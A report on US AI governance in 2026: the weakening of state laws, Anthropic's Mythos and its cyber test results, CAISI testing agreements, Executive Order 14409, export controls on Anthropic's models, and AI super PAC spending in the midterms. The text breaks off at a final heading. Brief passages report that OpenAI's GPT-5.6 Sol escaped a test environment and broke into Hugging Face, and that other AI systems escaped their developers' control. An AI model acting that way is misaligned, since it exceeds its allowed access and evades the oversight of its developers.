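The industry's campaign was the main reason state laws were weakened. Lobbying preceded both the veto of SB 1047 and Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act, and the provisions dropped were those that could have stopped a release or cost a company a lot of money. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, found the same pattern more widely. Strict state bills failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law. Lobbying was not the only cause, since California's expert group had not recommended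 a ban on dangerous releases either.

Attempts to block state AI laws outright mostly failed after 2024. The evidence that they provoked new laws is weaker. Wiener introduced SB 53 before the House passed the moratorium, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act six months before Trump's order. Hochul's deadline to sign the act was the end of the year regardless of the order, though her signature looked defiant. California's auditing laws followed a summer of alarming incidents, which explain their timing at least as well as resentment of Washington does.

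The campaign's clearest unintended effect was that its supporters had to offer more in exchange for preemption. In 2025 they wanted states to stop regulating and offered no frontier safety rules in return. By June 2026 they were offering ongoing independent assessment of large developers, and their July bill also contained emergency powers to halt a model. The fear that followed Anthropic's Mythos model in April and the July break-in probably explains much of this change. But the state laws mattered too, because companies wanted Congress to remove them, and the two defeats of 2025 had shown that Congress would not do so without getting something in return.

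## The White House's partial return to testing AI models in 2026

While Congress argued over its bills, the executive branch resumed testing AI models before release, and in June 2026 it forced two models off the market for nearly three weeks. The change began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April but declined to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

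### What Mythos could do

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some tests were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

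The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The researchers therefore concluded only that it could attack small, badly protected companies once it had access to their networks. They could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system.

Anthropic shared the model with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had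 rated as serious, and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had an incentive to publicise impressive figures, but Mozilla's fixes and the British tests are further evidence of the model's ability.

Repairs were much slower than discovery. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Officials in Washington quickly saw that as long as people can find flaws faster than they can fix them, it matters a great deal who gets such a model first.

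On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the heads of the big banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and models like it. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) noted that many of the executives were in Washington anyway. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

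Ten days later Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei, though the administration was fighting his company in court. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because Amodei insisted on restricting the military's use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one official complained the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and admitted the tactic was working. Another said every department except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models.

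### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

By early May the White House was discussing several kinds of oversight. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy, was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local agencies used them. On 6 May Hassett went further, saying the government was studying an order under which developers would release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, so Hassett was describing a licence, which accelerationists had been warning about for three years.

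CAISI, the renamed US safety institute, could move faster because it only had to extend existing arrangements. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had held similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, and had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give the centre versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what the model could do if someone stole it or got around its refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

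CAISI also announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. That was far more than its publications suggested, and it is the best evidence that testing continued through the political retreat of 2025. But the announcement did not list the models, the dangers the centre had tested for or the results. The total may count a quick check of a model already on sale the same as a month's work on an unreleased one. The agreements also did not require developers to act on the findings.

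The centre was poorly prepared to take on more work. In April the administration had appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it, then dismissed him within days. Unnamed officials said nobody had told them of his appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported that even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered the centre underfunded.

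### The cancelled signing of 21 May

On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying in.

David Sacks had left his post as the president's AI adviser in late March, but he still had influence with Trump and telephoned him that morning. One official quoted in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) said he did so "unbeknownst to anybody". Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who were both building frontier models, also spoke with Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reported that the campaign succeeded because it had sympathisers on the National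 Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office, and that OpenAI had supported the order.

Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) also quoted him as worrying that it "could have been a blocker". An anonymous source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using an insulting name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Three years after the extinction statement, opponents of a modest cybersecurity measure could still hurt it by associating it with safety advocates.

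The draft had practical problems. It allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, which is a long time when companies release models every few weeks. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. One industry source wondered why the Treasury would lead the search for software flaws when other agencies had far more experience. It was also unclear whether a company could share a model with allied governments during the 90 days.

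Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters. Days before the planned ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Bessent's faction still wanted the order. On 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed it in private.

Journalists disagreed about how much Sacks had won. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* described the signed text as narrowed. It credited Sacks with the shorter 30-day period, voluntary terms and coverage limited to advanced models, and said that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. But Frazier and Rozenshtein had quoted that clause from the leaked draft a week before the signing, and the draft's terms were already voluntary. Sacks may have won both points in earlier negotiations,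 but not by stopping the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the shelved and signed versions nearly identical.

The lobbying firm BGR compared the texts and found two notable changes. The 90 days had become 30, and the White House would now consult NIST through the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who works for the firm, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won a battle over the delay but "lost the war". That seems right judging by the text, and the delay itself set the government back less than two weeks.

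### What Executive Order 14409 covers

Most of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own defences. Trump gave officials 30 days to start strengthening military, intelligence and civilian networks, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The attorney general was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

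The part about frontier models gave officials 60 days to design a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects classified networks, decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

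A laboratory finishing a new model in September, for example, can ask the government whether the order covers it. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the laboratory can give officials access for up to 30 days before any other outside partner receives the model. The laboratory and the government then choose trusted partners together, such as a bank and an operating system maker, which use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before the public release. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start over these partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. The laboratory can refuse at any stage without violating the order.

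The June order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that tended to deceive its operators, unless the model was also very good at hacking. CAISI could still look for such dangers under its own agreements, but the order did not call for it.

Under the clause that reassured the industry, nothing in the section on frontier models shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not bar them from restricting a model under another law, and a later clause leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

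### Export controls and a voluntary delay

Anthropic had just released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic now needed permission to give any foreign person access to the models, whether a customer abroad or one of its own employees in California. It disabled both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the Commerce Department's step unprecedented.

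Officials worried about weaknesses that might let people misuse the models, according to the German broadcaster DW. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government did not publish the letter at the time, so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's description. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

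In late June, Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the arrangement an "ad hoc regulatory regime". On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, and to work with the government on protocols for releasing its models.

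Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to only about 20 companies, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. Fortune noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July.

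The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, concluded that Trump had built a licensing system without admitting it. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects that companies now know what may happen if they decline a request, and that no published rule limits what officials can ask for. It warns that a president could favour a company his family had invested in, or give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model.

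The think tank has no evidence that Trump did either of these things. It is more convincing on the main point. A White House request is harder to refuse two weeks after the Commerce Department has shut down a competitor's best products. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it supported the May draft and had a clear interest in good relations with the government. But a company that hopes to release a model on time now has little reason to risk refusing a request, even one described as voluntary.

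Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process, the government would hastily improvise its response to the next alarming model. That happened within three weeks. Trump had signed the order by then, but officials still had until the start of August to design the process, so they had no procedure to follow. Opponents of the order who had feared licensing ended up with something closer to a licence under the export laws, with fewer safeguards than the draft would have given them.

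In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of the model the administration had just delayed, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The June order had little to do with this kind of accident, because it was designed to control who could use a capable model and when. A model being tested inside its developer's own systems has no outside users yet.

### An unpublished framework and a renamed centre

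Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, about when it was due, but the administration declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. Secrecy is easier to justify for the classified tests, since a detailed list of what the NSA looks for could help a hostile government. It is less clear why the administration withheld basic rules such as how a developer applies, how long a review may take and whether a company can appeal.

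CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Security alone does not explain very well why it stopped, because the centre's 2025 reports on Chinese models had shown that it could publish useful results without giving hackers instructions, and the British institute was still publishing in December. Staff departures may explain some of it. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was running the centre as well as his own agency.

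On 29 September, after more reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump hosted a meeting and lunch on AI at the White House. He also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He prefers "super intelligence". That month he asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and carry out what he called "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did.

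Trump's pact resembles the pledges that President Biden obtained in July 2023, which also had no inspector. The dangers that companies promised to test for in 2023 mostly lay in the future, but by the time companies joined Trump's pact in 2026, models had recently broken into other people's computers.

CAISI was also renamed to match the new vocabulary, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former government employees, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Both sources spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

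Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argued that a small office might gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. CAISI never had the protections of an independent regulator, since the Commerce Secretary could already direct its work and the president could dismiss the secretary. The new arrangement is more worrying because the centre no longer publishes its results, so outsiders might not know if officials ignored, contradicted or suppressed them.

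The centre still had $10 million a year in November, despite hopes for more. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to increase the centre's funding. A developer can have selfish reasons to want this, because a well-staffed centre finishes reviews sooner and a government test reassures customers.

### How the system differs from the 2023 order

Trump revoked Biden's order partly on the grounds that it burdened industry excessively. A little over sixteen months later, he signed his own order setting up government testing of frontier models. The two systems work quite differently.

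| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training computation above a published threshold | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Scope | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence and self-copying; security of training runs and weights | Cyberattacks under the June order; other national security risks only through CAISSI's agreements |
| Legal force | Companies had to report, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary on paper, with export controls available to the government |
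| Who tests | Developers, who pass on their results | Government testers, with developers' cooperation |
| Power over releases | None | None in the order, but officials delayed or withdrew three models in June |
| What the public can see | Duties and thresholds, but not companies' reports | The June order, but not the framework, the threshold or recent test reports |

Newsom and California's expert group had both objected that training computation is a poor guide to risk. The new trigger answers that objection, because a test of hacking ability would catch a small model that happened to be dangerous. But officials can only run such a test on a model that exists, or nearly does. Under Biden's threshold, a developer knew years ahead whether it would have to report, and had to describe its plans and its protection against theft before training had finished. A developer in 2026 does not know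 what the threshold is and learns that its model has crossed it only when the NSA says so.

Government testing was an improvement on Biden's 2023 order, under which companies reported the results of their own tests and officials had to trust that they had tested thoroughly enough. CAISI's staff could run their own tests on versions of the models with safeguards removed. If they found something serious, though, they depended on the developer's goodwill or on the Commerce Department's willingness to write another letter.

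Biden could compel information, but his order gave him no way to stop a release. Trump's order compels nothing, yet his officials stopped two models and slowed a third. Safety advocates who wanted the government to be able to halt a dangerous model might welcome this, but export controls are poorly suited to the job. They concern foreigners' access, so they would not obviously cover a model that was dangerous in American hands, and they worked in June only because Anthropic cut off access for everyone. The emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act would have required an imminent catastrophic risk, an expiry date and a hearing, while Lutnick's letter came with no public findings.

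Both systems depend on executive orders, so Trump's successor could revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. The agreements with developers are more likely to last, because nobody has to defend them publicly, and they have already survived one change of party in the White House.

### Whether earlier safety work made the return possible

Safety advocates can argue that they had prepared for this moment by pressing for government testing when few politicians were interested. When Mythos appeared, the government already had a testing centre, methods and agreements that it would otherwise have had to create amid the alarm.

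The agreements are the strongest evidence for this. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to government testing in August 2024, so officials already had a starting point for deciding how to handle confidential weights and whose staff would see them. CAISI announced its three new partners four weeks after Mythos. Some of those negotiations may have started before Mythos, so the dates do not prove that it caused the agreements. But four weeks would have been very fast without earlier agreements to copy.

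Test methods also mattered, though the best documented ones were British. The AI Security Institute had been making its cyber tests harder since 2023, when models could barely complete beginners' tasks. It could therefore show how far Mythos surpassed its predecessors, so officials did not have to depend on a company's claims. This was especially useful in Washington, where some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to win back friends. But no source shows that Bessent or Wiles relied on the British results, and the bankers' meeting took place on the day of the announcement.

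The case is weakest for people. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials worsened its relations with Trump's advisers. Burns had the kind of technical background that the altruists had hoped to bring into government, but he lasted only days. Officials who had never belonged to the safety advocates' circle, chiefly Bessent and the national cyber director's staff, did most of the arguing for the order.

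The opposing claim is that security officials would have acted anyway. One of Axios's sources said the plan for Pentagon testing was under way before Mythos came out. In its 2025 action plan, the administration had already called for tests of cyber and biological risks. The NSA had decades of experience with software flaws, and a Treasury secretary unfamiliar with the alignment problem could still worry that hackers might empty bank accounts. A short pre-release review also had support outside the safety movement. Frazier had proposed one with Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House.

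The government would very likely have acted on Mythos even without the work of 2023, but it is harder to know what it would have done. The export letter of 12 June gives some idea, because it did not depend on the safety institutes. One department used an old power to cut off access without consulting the others, then spent eighteen days working out how to restore it. The testing agreements let officials examine a model before deciding whether to restrict it, an option that probably would not have existed in April without the institute Biden created.

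The security officials also decided which parts of the earlier work to use, and the safety advocates who had made the testing possible had little say in its purpose. The officials adopted pre-release testing for cyberattacks because it addressed a danger they already understood. They gave the NSA the final say, while NIST had only a consultative role, through the Commerce Secretary. They did not restore compulsory reporting or make loss of control a reason for review.

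## AI money and voters in the 2026 US midterm elections

While Congress and the White House argued over AI rules, technology investors and safety advocates each tried to influence who would write them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). They spent most of it in primaries, well before the general election on 3 November.

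### Fairshake's example

The AI industry took its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent over $130 million on the 2024 general elections through super PACs, chiefly Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund and using it to punish candidates who want stricter regulation and to reward allies and possible allies in both parties. The ads need not mention the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries of March 2026, AI and crypto groups mostly ran ads about fighting President Trump and supporting liberal policies.

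Fairshake's most famous success was the defeat of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, in 2024. Trump carried Ohio by eleven points that year, so Brown might well have lost anyway. But the threat of such opposition works if legislators believe it. Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career". Congress soon passed a major crypto law. Two Democratic senators the industry had supported, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, voted for it, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

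### Leading the Future and the missing $74 million

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in announced funding. Josh Vlasto, a former Fairshake adviser, runs it with Zac Moffatt. The group wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, reported that it aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission, and has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI.

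In January 2026 the Leading the Future network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists only $50.3 million, including about $0.2 million in bank interest. NOTUS (2026) reports the outside donations received by the network's two affiliates.

| Donor, August to December 2025 | Amount |
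|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, through their firm | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $25 million |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $0.1 million |
| Ron Conway, an investor, to Think Big | $0.5 million |
| Joe Lonsdale's company, to American Mission | $0.25 million |
| Total donations in the filings | $50.85 million |
| Total the network announced | $125 million |

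Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) puts the total raised by the three committees at $50.8 million. This excludes the $5 million that Leading the Future passed to each of its two affiliates, since including those transfers would count $10 million twice.

That leaves about $74 million, most of which had probably been promised but not yet given. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave a second $25 million in early 2026. If the network counted both second instalments in advance, that would explain $50 million of the gap. The other $24 million could have gone to nonprofits, which do not report their donors to the election commission. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, but the three committees reported only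 $49.6 million, so about $20 million was held outside them. This explanation fits the figures, but it is a guess about how the network counted.

The Brockmans never gave their second $25 million. Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reports that in June Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had announced that no outside political group spoke for it. In July some of its staff promised a total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a competing super PAC that Democratic organisers had founded. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future claimed more than $140 million for its whole network. By July, however, the super PAC itself had received only a little over $75 million. It reported no new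 donations between July and September, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

A few months after Leading the Future started, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want AI safeguards. Its structure is similar to Leading the Future's, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, a bipartisan super PAC, and a nonprofit called Public First Action. Carson planned to raise about $50 million and said he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public opinion than $100 million and 15%.

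Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. Journalists widely assumed that the money would pay for election ads, but in April Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said openly that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

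Transformer suggested that Public First had benefited from the confusion, since politicians and donors thought a rich company was behind its election campaigns. That was a fair criticism in April, because its super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million of spending. By the end of June, the condition on Anthropic's gifts mattered much less. Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic. As lawyers usually read the tax rules, such a nonprofit can spend just under half its money on elections. Even if it held the full $80 million, it could have spent at most $40 million on candidates, which was less than the $60 million other donors had given. Anthropic's gifts could pay for public education while the other donors' money went to the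 campaigns.

The restriction is also looser than it sounds. Public First Action ran an ad saying New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad may not count as political activity because it does not tell anyone how to vote.

Public First campaigns for transparency, which made its own funding awkward. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Public First gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June. The law does not require the nonprofit to name the donors. Some of the disclosed money came from people with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the bipartisan super PAC $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. Critics had asked in 2023 who was paying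 for the altruists' policy fellows, and by 2026 opponents of safety rules could describe the main campaign for those rules as a way for one AI company to fight another.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a 35-year-old state legislator and former engineer at the data company Palantir, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act and wanted to write more AI safety rules in Congress. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary would in effect decide the seat. In an early ad, the group warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation.

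Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology companies' political money, told NPR in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use the result to threaten other candidates.

Public First defended Bores, and the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him by Sledge's count, 42% of everything they spent in the primaries. Sataua's figures are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. A super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, who supports AI regulation, spent another $3.3 million supporting him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

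On 23 June Bores finished second, a few thousand votes behind another state legislator, Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had not attacked Lasher, who had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres.

People on both sides doubted that the industry had won much. Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had nearly gotten him elected to Congress. He also pointed out that Leading the Future had not celebrated. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, is much friendlier to the industry. In remarks reproduced by Encode AI, he wrote that it was not crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, since Lasher's moratorium could hurt AI companies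 more.

Calvin is right that the attacks made Bores famous, but his account leaves out the $18 million that Public First and Larsen's group spent supporting Bores. A little-known candidate in a crowded field can expect to rise in the polls with that much help. The attacks probably helped him mainly by bringing in these defenders, who might otherwise have spent their money elsewhere. His defeat does not show that money buys elections, because his supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two to one.

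If the super PACs aimed to frighten other politicians, their success is hard to measure because candidates who kept quiet about AI are hard to count. At least one candidate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, did not keep quiet. He had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and campaigned against the super PACs' money. He won his race for the state Senate in the same week that Bores lost.

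### The general election

Leading the Future became cautious after New York. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although its network had $34 million in cash. Sledge analysed federal records and independent race ratings for The Intercept and found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how much voters disliked AI.

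A group looking for allies in Congress would spend first in primaries even if voters loved AI. Few people vote in primaries, so an ad campaign may go further there, and in a safe seat (one that a party is almost sure to win) the primary winner goes to Congress. This could explain some of the spending pattern, but not why so much money went unspent. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of the campaign, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

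The table shows close races in which AI groups spent money. Its figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and exclude crypto money.

| Race | AI money | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million, Leading the Future's network and a data-centre group | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
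| Maine, Senate | $810,000, the same group | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000, the same group | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000, including an ad by the same group | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000, Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000, Leading the Future, in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
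| Florida, 25th District | $260,000, Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | $857,000, Public First | Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000, Public First, in the primary | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000, Public First, in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000, Public First, and $977,000 from Larsen's group in the primary | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |

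Nine of the ten Republicans lost and both Democrats won, so party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. The Republicans Public First backed also did badly, except for Ricketts, who was running against an independent.

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The industry's money clearly gave Andrews a good line of attack. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas, where AI groups spent very little, and in Texas, where White lists crypto spending but no AI money, so Graham could easily have lost even if the AI industry had spent nothing.

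North Carolina shows that early victories can be misleading. In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that three candidates supported by Leading the Future had won Republican primaries, which "all but" guaranteed them seats in Congress. One of them, Buckhout, was running in a district that had just become more favourable to Republicans, but she lost to the incumbent, Don Davis, after the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her.

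### How safe seats inflate a win rate

Super PACs often publish the share of their candidates who won, but a high win rate does not show that their spending changed any votes. Suppose a super PAC supports 20 candidates, 16 in safe seats and 4 in races with even odds, and its ads change no votes. Its candidates will still win all 16 safe seats and, on average, 2 of the other 4 races, for a win rate of 90%. If it then spends $1 million supporting another 20 candidates in safe seats, at $50,000 each, it can expect to win 38 of 40 races, or 95%, still without changing a vote.

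Fairshake reported a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White, in *Election results*, calls a race competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party. Fairshake also failed to beat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of crypto spending.

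The AI groups Leading the Future and Public First had won most of their primaries. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of Leading the Future's first 28 candidates had won, one had lost, and two had yet to face a primary. Public First had won every race except Bores's. Both networks could have picked candidates who were already likely to win, so their records are weak evidence that they persuaded voters.

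White's headline figures combine AI and crypto groups, and reflect crypto more than AI. The day after the election, she reported that these groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, $64 million of it in the Ohio race. Crypto groups spent about $170 million on the midterms, more than twice as much as AI groups.

Even in the competitive races, it is impossible to tell how many votes AI money changed, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it. The groups chose whom to help partly by looking at the polls. Opposing groups often spent money in the same race, and many of the ads were about issues other than AI. The national swing to the Democrats in 2026 was also large enough to obscure differences of a few points. A better test would compare similar candidates whom a super PAC helped or ignored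 for reasons unrelated to their chances, but there were too few close races for that.

The money may also have influenced legislators who never faced an attack. Members of Congress feared Fairshake because people believed it had ended Brown's career, so his return should weaken its threats, and probably those of its imitators.

### What voters wanted, and how much they cared

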